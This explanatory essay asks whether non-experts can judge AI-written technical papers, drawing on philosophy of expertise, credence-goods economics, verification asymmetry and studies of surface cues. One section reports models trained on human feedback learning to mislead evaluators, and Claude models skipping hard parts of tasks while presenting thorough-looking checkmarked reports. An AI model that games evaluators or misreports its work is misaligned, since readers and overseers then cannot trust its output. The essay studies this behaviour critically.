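# Can non-experts judge AI-written technical work? Verifying long texts outside one's own field

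## What it takes to judge a text one could not have written

AI systems now write technical papers, proofs and reports in fields that take years to learn, and many of their readers lack that training. Whether such readers can tell a sound text from an unsound one is an old question about expertise. Philosophers, economists and sociologists worked on it for decades before computers could write papers, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

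A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Chat assistants run on language models. A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that runs experiments or calculations over many steps and writes up the result. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before any journal has accepted it. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers who know the subject, and they recommend accepting, changing or rejecting it.

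Here, a non-expert reader is anyone who lacks the training to check a text's technical claims, including a chemist reading about economics. A domain expert does research in the text's field.

### Five questions about one text

Judging whether a paper is good means answering at least five separate questions. Do its parts agree with each other? Is it correct? Does it honestly report what the authors did? Is it new? Does it matter?

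Suppose a paper reports that mixing a certain salt into concrete slows the rusting of the steel bars inside by 30 percent. The paper could be coherent and honest but still incorrect, because a humidity sensor was faulty throughout. The 30 percent figure could be correct but the paper dishonest, if the researchers made up half of their measurements and happened to guess well. The paper could be incoherent, giving the dose as 2 percent in the summary and 0.2 percent in the methods section, even though the finding is correct. Everything in the paper could be true but the result not new, because a Norwegian laboratory published it in 1987. Or the result could be true and new but unnecessary, because builders already have a coating that stops the rust altogether.

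Almost anyone who reads slowly can find the two doses. The sensor, the invented measurements, the Norwegian paper and the coating each require a different kind of knowledge, and answering one of the five questions usually teaches a reader little about the other four.

A reader can judge whether a text is right by direct checking or by indirect evidence. Direct checking means testing the text's own claims and steps, for instance by redoing the arithmetic or repeating the experiment. Indirect evidence consists of facts about the author, the process or other people's verdicts that bear on whether the text is right, such as the laboratory's good record or another group's report of the same figure. Hearing that someone else repeated the experiment therefore counts as indirect evidence.

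### Believing on someone else's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a rational person cannot do without indirect evidence. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but had no evidence of his own for either. He had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubted that any amount of effort would get him the evidence for relativity.

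Hardwig considers a layman and an expert who believes some claim. The layman has not done the inquiry behind the claim and is not competent to do it. He cannot weigh the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. He can still have good reasons to think that the expert did the inquiry, and Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the layman's own belief rational. Otherwise a very large share of what people believe in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, because each person would hold a smaller part of the evidence.

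The layman's reasons, though, concern the expert and add nothing to the case for the claim. The evidence for relativity does not get stronger when one more person learns that physicists have it. Hardwig therefore does not call these reasons evidence for the claim. One expert may vouch for another, who relies on a third, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence itself.

From this Hardwig draws a conclusion that many readers will dislike, which is that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not read up on an illness and then make his own diagnosis. A layman may raise an objection, even a devastating one, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is devastating. What the layman can reasonably do is question the witness, by asking whether the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Where the experts themselves disagree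 and the layman cannot rank them, Hardwig concedes that he has to suspend belief or pick a side on nonrational grounds. (Later philosophers have been more hopeful about ways to choose between experts.)

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they needed. Hardwig notes that many authors of such an article will not know how a given number in it was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

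Still, some person had done the work behind each number in that article. If a research agent runs a calculation and writes the paper, and the person who posts it could not check it, the chain of trust may not end with a human. Readers then need reasons to think that the agent did the work and did it competently, and it has no degree or career for them to look up. Hardwig's argument does not rule out such trust, but the reasons would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system's record on similar tasks or a domain expert who went through the work.

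### Credence goods

Deferring would be less risky if mistakes always came to light later. Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a "search good", which the buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine as an example of an "experience good", which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot readily judge even after use. Car repair is the standard case. The customer can tell whether the car now runs, but *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) points out that the customer cannot tell whether the repair was necessary.

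Some evidence suggests that ignorance hurts buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Ignorance may not explain the whole gap, since doctors may also be healthier or warier of surgery. Chiu and Karni describe clearer evidence from a field experiment in Athens, where taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route.

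A technical text can be a purer credence good than a car repair, because the reader may have no test as simple as whether the engine starts. A planner who relies on the 30 percent figure for concrete may retire before any bridge shows whether the figure was right. Computer code is a partial exception, since the reader can see whether it runs, but code that runs can still be wrong. Darby and Karni traced the problem to the combination of the customer's ignorance and the fact that the same firm diagnoses the fault and repairs it. Someone who asks an AI system which statistical analysis a data set needs, and then has it do the analysis, is in much the same position. The economists were mostly concerned with cheating, but a language model can simply be wrong, and the reader is no better able to notice that.

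Dulleck and Kerschbamer list some partial cures, including warranties and the separation of doctors from pharmacies. They also repeat the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk of the car. The customer then knows that the mechanic replaced it, and may be able to see whether it was broken.

### When checking is easier than producing

The advice works because looking at a part is much easier than replacing one. For some intellectual work, the difference in difficulty between checking and doing is extreme. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but anyone given them can confirm in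 a split second that they are right.

In both cases the rules state exactly what counts as a solution, and everything the checker needs is on the page. A research paper is seldom like that. In the discussion beneath *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), one contributor considers a paper on whether a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for badly faked data, or for signs that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the one that worked. But the contributor thinks a single paper does not contain enough information to tell reliably whether its result is basically correct. That seems right for most experimental work, because the reader cannot examine the tissue samples, the instruments or the discarded analyses. Mathematics is closer to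 the Sudoku, since a full proof contains its whole argument, and a proof written as computer code is closer still.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues more generally against the claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The claim draws support from computer science, where "NP" is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. But this class includes only problems selected for being easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

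Some commenters replied that a customer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Others objected that verifying, in the technical sense, means checking a proof that comes with the answer, and the programmer in the example had not supplied one. Commenters also pointed out that people ordinarily find it easier to review a paper than to write one. One response was that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost no one would feel competent to review if a missed error meant a death sentence. The reply to this was that no one would feel competent to write a paper under those conditions either.

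The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Checking that a paper is probably fine, or catching a fair share of the bad ones, usually takes less work than writing a paper, but certifying that a particular paper contains no serious error can take more work than writing it did, especially if its author had a reason to hide one.

Another example from the thread reverses Cook's arithmetic. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but a reader given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author also supplies the primes, the reader can check this instantly. The difficulty of checking a result therefore depends heavily on what the author provides with it.

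Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, gives a practical version of the optimistic view in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but if a second AI system points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. One of Wentworth's commenters, who had looked at entries from a contest in hiding malicious behaviour inside innocent-looking code, thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

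That is encouraging, but it is one person's impression. Another commenter objected that confirming faults one at a time never shows that none are left. Hardwig also points out that judging an objection can require training the reader lacks. A layperson who doubts a reported flaw in code can at least run the program and see whether the attack works, but they can't run anything to settle a dispute over whether the FoxO researchers chose the right control group.

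### Grades of outsider

How well outsiders can judge a text depends largely on what kind of expertise they have. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a set of notes by Reagle (2009), summarises a scale of expertise developed by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. The lowest level is "beer-mat knowledge", the sort of fact that fits on a coaster but doesn't enable anyone to do anything, just as knowing how a bishop moves isn't enough to play chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but is adequate only for settled science. People with primary source knowledge have read a field's own literature but may still not know what its specialists consider important. People with "interactional expertise" can talk with the specialists but cannot do their work. The highest level is "contributory" expertise, held by the domain experts who do the work themselves.

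A layperson's understanding of a technical field usually stops at popular accounts. A scientist from another field can also follow the journals to some extent, and brings some statistics and a general sense of how research goes wrong. But that scientist still lacks the specialists' working knowledge, such as which instrument drifts or which standard assumption they stopped believing five years ago.

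Collins is the best-documented case of interactional expertise. After nearly a decade among physicists who study gravitational waves, he passed as one of them in an "imitation game", a test in which judges read a pretender's answers to technical questions. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out giveaways of style, so the game tested how well he could discuss the physics in words. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument from 2000 that shows what someone can achieve through such discussion. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced its noise to the required level, and that the extra length of the full 4-kilometre instrument would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

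To most readers that sounds decisive. Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled", an arrangement the large detector would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add its own noise, though he considered this tedious engineering rather than a fundamental obstacle. In notes written for publication, Collins stops the transcript just before this question and invites readers to work out what to ask next. He tells them that those who cannot have less interactional expertise than he does, however well they feel they have followed the clear explanation so far.

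Collins and Evans hold that peer review would be impossible if reviewers did not have interactional expertise. But this expertise has limits. A reviewer of the 2007 book for American Scientist noted that Collins could neither perform the relevant experiments nor work through the mathematics, and checking a physics paper directly often means doing those two things. Collins later tried to work out for himself some principles of how to analyse gravitational-wave data, and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

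## Why a wrong text can look right to an outsider

Most readers couldn't have come up with Collins's question about the LIGO prototype, but they still form an opinion of what they read. They rely largely on surface cues, which are features they can see without expertise and take as signs of quality, such as fluent prose, equations, a long list of references or length. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because polished writing used to take a lot of work, and researchers who put in that work had often been careful with the experiment too. A surface cue helps readers judge a paper as long as sound papers have it more often than unsound ones.

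### What polish is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a cue is worth. It is simplest with odds instead of percentages:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of sound papers with the cue ÷ share of unsound papers with the cue)

Suppose half of the papers in a field are sound, and polished writing appears in 90 percent of the sound papers and 30 percent of the unsound ones. Polish is then three times as common in sound papers as in unsound ones, and statisticians call this figure of 3 the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:1 by 3 gives odds of 3:1, so a reader who notices the polish can raise their confidence that a paper is sound from 50 to 75 percent.

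Now suppose that everyone starts writing with AI, and polish appears in 95 percent of the sound papers and 90 percent of the unsound ones. The ratio of these rates drops to about 1.06, and polish raises the reader's confidence that a paper is sound from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

A reader who accepts every polished paper and rejects the rest would have been right 80 percent of the time before AI but is now right about 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Nothing on the page shows this change, so someone who learned to read papers before AI will still feel 75 percent sure of a polished one. Clumsy writing is still a bad sign, since only a third of clumsy papers are now sound, but these papers have fallen from 40 percent of the total to 7.5 percent, so the reader seldom sees that sign.

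The calculation also assumes that half of all papers remain sound. AI may make unsound papers easier to produce without helping as much with sound ones, because a sound paper still needs a working experiment. If the number of unsound papers doubled and the number of sound ones stayed the same, the starting odds that a paper is sound would be 1 to 2, and a polished paper would have about a 35 percent chance of being sound.

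### Complex prose in two million preprints

Those figures are made up, but there is real data on one kind of polish. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Science, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

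To find out which authors had used AI, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to estimate what fraction of a newer abstract a model had written, and counted a preprint as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10 percent.

They measured the complexity of the writing with an old readability formula, the Flesch score, turned upside down:

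complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. On all three sites, preprints written without AI were more likely to be published if their abstracts were more complex. AI-assisted preprints had more complex abstracts on average, but among them, those with more complex abstracts were less likely to be published.

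The reversal is easy to exaggerate. One can use the regression coefficients in the study's supplement to calculate how the odds of publication change when complexity rises by 20 points, roughly the effect of adding a syllable to every fourth word. The adjusted figures account for each preprint's field and the month it appeared. All the figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

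| Site | Without AI | AI-assisted | Without AI, adjusted | AI-assisted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

A 4 percent change in the odds moves a paper with a 50 percent chance of publication by about one percentage point. So, at least by this measure, complex prose was only a weak sign of quality before AI, and it is now a weak sign of low quality. The researchers found the same pattern in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, ICLR 2024, using reviewers' scores instead of publication. For every 20 points of complexity, scores on a ten-point scale were about 0.1 higher for papers written without AI and about 0.06 lower for papers written with it.

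The researchers also found the reversal for long words, for clauses built on "-ing" verbs and for promotional words, which made up 1.64 percent of AI-assisted abstracts on arXiv and 0.97 percent of the rest. It was much weaker for sentence length. This fits what Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, a study of 21 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. The vocabulary of the abstracts became sharply more complex in 2024, while their sentence structure became simpler. Hard words are probably more likely than long sentences to strike readers from outside a field as a sign of learning.

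Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science, which is plausible, but their study does not establish it. The 10 percent threshold groups authors who had a model fix a few phrases with those who had it write everything. If authors with little to report use the model more, complexity in that group may simply reflect how much of the text the model wrote. The researchers say that they have not shown cause and effect, that their detector looks only at abstracts, and that it misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Publication also depends on the judgment of reviewers, who see the prose too, and it provides little direct evidence of whether a result is correct.

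The volume figures affect the other half of the Bayes calculation. After their first AI-assisted preprint, researchers posted 36 percent more preprints on arXiv than comparable researchers who had not used AI, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN. Many of the extra papers may be good, and the gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English had probably been the obstacle. But reviewers have more to read, and Mathijs de Vaan, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (*LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*) that they now also face weaker articles that "look really good on the outside".

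All of this data is from before mid-2024, when AI use was still patchy. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22 percent of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, but no more than 9 percent in mathematics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined keywords common in AI writing, variety of vocabulary and density of scientific terms, and concluded that the effect on research as a whole remains limited. The two results are compatible, because the language of a field can stay much the same overall while its weakest papers come to sound more like its best.

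### Awe of what one cannot follow

Equations also impress people. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether they do so even when they are meaningless. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics.

Eriksson recruited 200 Americans online, all with a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each read two abstracts from good journals, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", followed by an equation. He had adapted this addition from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential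 effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the nonsense equation 4.7 points higher than the other. The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences gave it 6.6 extra points, and the 31 with degrees in other areas such as education gave it 13.9. The 69 people from mathematics, science and technology gave it 1.3 points less, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The 16 people from medicine were too few to draw any conclusion about. Experience in reading research did not help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

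The participants were educated, and most could broadly follow the work they were judging, so they were much like specialists reading outside their own field. The effect is modest, however. At 4.7 points, it is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings, and the study used only two abstracts and one equation. Eriksson also points out that something other than mathematical training may have made the scientists less susceptible.

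An earlier experiment suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people from being misled. As Eriksson recounts it, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people explanations of psychological phenomena, some with irrelevant information about the brain. Non-experts found explanations with this information more satisfying, while neuroscientists found them no more satisfying, and sometimes less. The non-experts included students who were taking a neuroscience class, so a little training was evidently not enough. The irrelevant information had its largest effect on bad explanations, where it hid faults that people otherwise noticed. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the basic effect in 2015.

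Eriksson added a nonsense sentence whose equation had no connection to the rest of the abstract. A language model produces equations and technical vocabulary as easily as any other text, and most of them will be at least relevant to the topic. A relevant equation with an error in it is harder for an outsider to dismiss than Eriksson's.

### Non-experts and AI answers

In difficult fields, looking things up may help an outsider surprisingly little. In 2023 Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly, although they could use the whole web apart from AI assistants and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would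 have given 25 percent. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that resist searching, so most statements in an ordinary paper will be easier to look up than these.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025) tested whether the explanations that usually come with AI answers help readers judge them, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They measured the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, as given by its internal probabilities. They also measured the discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

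People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they saw the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the explanations were changed to reflect the model's confidence. The model's confidence was therefore a useful signal of its reliability, but the default explanations did not convey it to readers.

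Most of the other direct evidence is about medical advice, which almost everyone sometimes reads as a non-expert. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that people in many studies judged AI answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians' answers. The AI answers also tended to be longer, so the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found may partly explain these ratings. But the extra detail may also help patients. The clinicians who checked the answers in these studies found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors.

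The introduction to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than those of human clinicians, even when the AI's advice was demonstrably incorrect. It also mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following advice on eating less salt.

*But it sounded confident*, an experiment on chatbot advice in various health scenarios, found better judgement among the public. Participants generally recognised accurate advice and often spotted inaccurate advice, though they were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low in risk. The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone between confident and tentative, but this made little difference because participants thought it sounded confident either way. Disclaimers made people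 only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario.

Laypeople can check medical advice against their experience of their own bodies, their past illnesses and what they have heard doctors recommend over a lifetime. Few people have comparable experience for checking a claim about protein folding or monetary policy. If laypeople still miss errors in medical advice, they will probably miss more in a technical paper.

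### When approval becomes the target

AI's fluent writing makes surface cues less reliable, and training may also select for those cues directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chat assistants, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that is merely convincing, training also rewards convincing wrong answers.

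In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators only a few minutes to judge each answer a model had written to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem. Training the models on human feedback made them better at persuading the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programming problems. The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this effect without anyone telling the models to mislead.

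Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thinks that AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it actually good, especially where the work is hard to check (*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Redwood Research, April 2026). He had been using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on large and difficult tasks with little supervision. He often believed he was making decent progress and found out later that things had gone much less well.

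In one case Greenblatt asked a model for a small research project that included reproducing a published result. The model often skipped substantial parts of it and did not mention this in the write-up. He found that it tended to leave out the trickier parts, where nobody could see at a glance whether it had finished. The reports on such unfinished work often had a long list of everything the model had done, sometimes with checkmarks, which makes the work look thorough to a reader who is not going to open the files. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. He doubts that the models are sabotaging the work and blames the way developers grade hard-to-check work in training.

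A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On a hard task, the grader often cannot tell real success from apparent success, so both earn the same reward, and apparent success takes less effort. On easy tasks, apparent success is real success, so a developer who tests only on those will see nothing wrong.

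Other commenters agreed with much of the description but disagreed about its significance. An employee of an AI company accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but said it showed up less in most of the uses they had seen. They thought the models were following crude habits from training rather than pursuing a strategy, which makes the problem easier to detect and measure. Another commenter noted that people in large organisations also oversell their work and hide mistakes, because seeming competent gets them hired and promoted, and suspected that the fault is easier to correct in an AI system than in a company. Someone replied that a person caught lying is usually ashamed and can lose their job.

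In a further reply, a commenter argued that some work is hard to check only at first. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed, and developers could train on such delayed results. The commenter conceded that this won't work for questions like whether a research programme is conceptually sound, where experts may still disagree after years. One commenter worried more about honest mistakes. A future system might try its best, fail at the hard part, and produce a solution that looks right to people and to itself.

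For an outsider, that last case is just as bad as overselling, because the text looks the same either way. The claim about the rate of improvement rests mostly on Greenblatt's own experience, and he says his way of working probably brings out the problem more than typical use does. A commenter compared his account with that of the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who wrote a physics paper with Claude. But nobody in the discussion had measured appearance and substance separately. That would mean asking outsiders and domain experts to rate the same work from successive models and checking whether the gap between their ratings grows.

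The behaviour may also be temporary. A few days after the post, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and one commenter found it better at some of these things, particularly at finishing the whole task. For tasks like his own, Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year and a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and a quick human check achieves little.

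### Spotting AI is different from spotting error

Some readers hope to protect themselves by learning to recognise AI writing. This is hard to do, and it answers a different question.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate short pieces of news on separate scales for whether a human or a machine had written them and whether they were legitimate or fake. The participants could not reliably tell human writing from machine writing, whichever of six models had produced it. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98 percent of the pieces were machine-written, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The models were also old, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and the study tested news items rather than technical papers.

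Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be poor at finding errors. Loth and colleagues note that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, among abstracts at one fairly high level of complexity, AI assistance was associated with 8 to 21 percent lower odds of publication, depending on the site, after adjusting for field and month. A 21 percent drop in the odds would lower a 50 percent chance of publication to about 44 percent. A reader who rejected every AI-assisted paper would therefore reject a great deal of good work.

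Knowing that an AI wrote a text can also lower a reader's opinion of it, even when the content is correct. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* cites a study in which physicians who did not know who had written each medical answer rated the AI's answers above those of other physicians. It also cites research from several fields in which people became wary of content once they knew that it came from an AI.

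General suspicion of AI does not help outsiders spot a wrong text. People who distrust every text equally are no better at picking out the wrong one than people who trust every text, because they still need a way to tell the texts apart. Suspicion also may not lead them to consult an expert. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* surveyed 115 people. Only 6 percent considered AI health information more trustworthy than traditional sources, and 62 percent were at least moderately concerned about its accuracy, yet 78 percent had not discussed the AI's information with a health professional.

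### What an outsider can still catch

Outsiders do have a few ways to spot a wrong text, and Eriksson's experiment offers an example. The participants with scientific or technical degrees were mostly outsiders too, since the abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, but the nonsense equation did not impress them. Participants could have caught it without any mathematics by checking what its symbols stood for, because the abstract did not define them. The added sentence also referred to "sequential effects" that appeared nowhere else.

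Undefined terms are also worth looking for in AI-written papers. In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who had written papers with Claude complained that it kept making up phrases such as "compilation gaps". A newcomer to the field takes these for established terms, while an expert finds them awkward or meaningless. The newcomer can check a phrase by looking for a definition in the paper and then searching for the phrase in other people's work.

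Spotting contradictions takes even less background. Anyone can notice that the concrete paper from the earlier example gives a dose of 2 percent on one page and 0.2 percent on another. Readers can often recognize overclaiming too, by comparing the summary with the results. If the salt "prevents corrosion" in the summary but the results section reports 30 percent less rust in twelve samples over one winter, a reader with no chemistry can see that the summary is overstated. Greenblatt found that models often did mention the parts of a task they had skipped, but inconspicuously, for example in a list of limitations that did not make clear they had simply left something out. An outsider who reads that list first and compares it with what the paper was supposed to do may learn more than from the summary.

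These checks are much more useful for detecting unsound papers than for confirming sound ones. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a careful outsider finds a serious contradiction in 40 percent of unsound papers and 5 percent of sound ones. If a paper is initially as likely to be sound as unsound, finding a contradiction lowers the chance that it is sound to about 11 percent. Finding none raises that chance only to about 61 percent, because most unsound papers have no contradiction that this reader can see. AI systems can also search their own drafts for mismatched numbers, and each time they remove one without fixing the underlying research, the absence of visible contradictions becomes slightly weaker evidence that a paper is sound.

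Outsiders can also ask someone else. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients whose AI diagnosis conflicted with their doctor's rarely sided with the AI. Most asked the doctor to explain or saw another doctor. They needed no medical training to notice the disagreement, and they took it to someone who could judge it. The reader of an AI-written paper often has no second source to compare it with. A suspicious phrase or a missing definition can also give the reader a reason to ask, but papers for specialists leave many genuine terms undefined, so the problem may be a fault in the paper or a gap in the reader's knowledge.

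## How errors hide in a long document

Eriksson's participants read abstracts, and most of the people in the AI studies judged short answers. A full technical paper may be 20 or 200 pages long. Longer papers are more likely to contain an error, and the error is harder to find.

### A hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each has a 99 percent chance of being right. Suppose also that the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every step is right is then

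0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An author who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step argument without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, the figure rises to about 90 percent, but it falls back to 37 percent for a paper with 1,000 steps. A reader who looks at any one page can hardly tell the two levels of reliability apart.

Nobody knows these percentages for a real paper, and the assumptions are rough. Steps are rarely independent, because an author who misunderstands a definition will misuse it everywhere. Suppose the 100 steps came in ten blocks of ten, and each block had a 99 percent chance of being entirely right and was otherwise entirely wrong. The average step would be as reliable as before, but the chance of a faultless paper would rise to 90 percent, and the remaining papers would each have at least ten errors. Steps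 also differ in difficulty. If 90 of them were certain and the other ten were each 90 percent reliable, the chance of a faultless paper would be 35 percent, and any errors would be among those ten steps. Authors also catch some of their own mistakes. A careful author who reaches an absurd result on page 30 will look back for the cause and may find it on page 12, so a finished paper should have fewer errors than the first attempt.

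Questions with short answers avoid much of this trouble, because a marker can compare the final number with an answer key. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI contrasts such questions with ten research problems that one of its models had attempted. These problems required complete arguments in specialised fields, and OpenAI says the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

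### Checking a sample

Few readers check every step. Suppose that a paper has 60 steps, that three of them are wrong, and that a reader checks ten at random. Even a perfect checker, who recognises every error they look at, misses all three if they lie among the 50 steps left unchecked. The chance of that is

(50/60) × (49/59) × (48/58) ≈ 0.57

Now take a reader who recognises an error only 30 percent of the time when looking straight at it. The ten steps contain no errors with a probability of 0.573, one error with 0.358, two with 0.066 and three with 0.004. This reader overlooks each error with a probability of 0.7, so the chance of missing everything is

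0.573 + 0.358 × 0.7 + 0.066 × 0.7² + 0.004 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.86

Finding nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that a paper is faultless. If half of such papers had three wrong steps and the other half had none, finding no errors in a sample should raise the perfect checker's confidence from 50 to 64 percent, but the weaker reader's only to 54 percent.

Checking more steps helps, but slowly. The perfect checker would need to check 38 of the 60 steps to bring the chance of missing all three errors below 5 percent. The weaker reader would still miss all three 34 percent of the time after checking all 60 steps. Errors are also harder to find in papers that have fewer of them. If only one step is wrong, the perfect checker who samples ten steps misses it 83 percent of the time.

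These figures assume that the reader picks steps at random, is equally likely to recognise any error, and never mistakes a correct step for a wrong one. None of this reliably holds for outsiders, who tend to check the steps they can follow, which are probably the easy ones. Suppose the three errors are all among the 15 hardest steps. A domain expert who knows which steps are hard and checks ten of them perfectly misses every error only 2 percent of the time. An outsider who checks ten of the other 45 steps will find none. The 30 percent may also be an average over very different kinds of error. A reader who spots most arithmetic slips but no misused theorems gains nothing by rereading the theorems.

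### Which steps matter

An error can ruin a paper or make no difference to it, depending on what else relies on the faulty step. Suppose the researchers in the concrete example divide the weight of rust on each steel bar by the bar's surface area, and get the area wrong by a factor of two. If they make this mistake for all the bars, every rust rate in the paper is wrong, but the error cancels out when they compare treated and untreated bars, and the 30 percent reduction survives. If they make it only for the treated bars, fewer rates are wrong, but so is the main result. An outsider who discovered that every rate was off by a factor of two might reasonably think the paper was worthless, even though the error didn't affect its main result.

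Mathematicians usually prove smaller results, called lemmas, and then use them to prove the main theorem. If the theorem relies on a false lemma on page 5, the next 50 pages may be careful reasoning from a false starting point. The theorem could still be true, and sometimes the author can repair the proof with a weaker lemma. An error in a side remark that the proof never uses only needs a correction.

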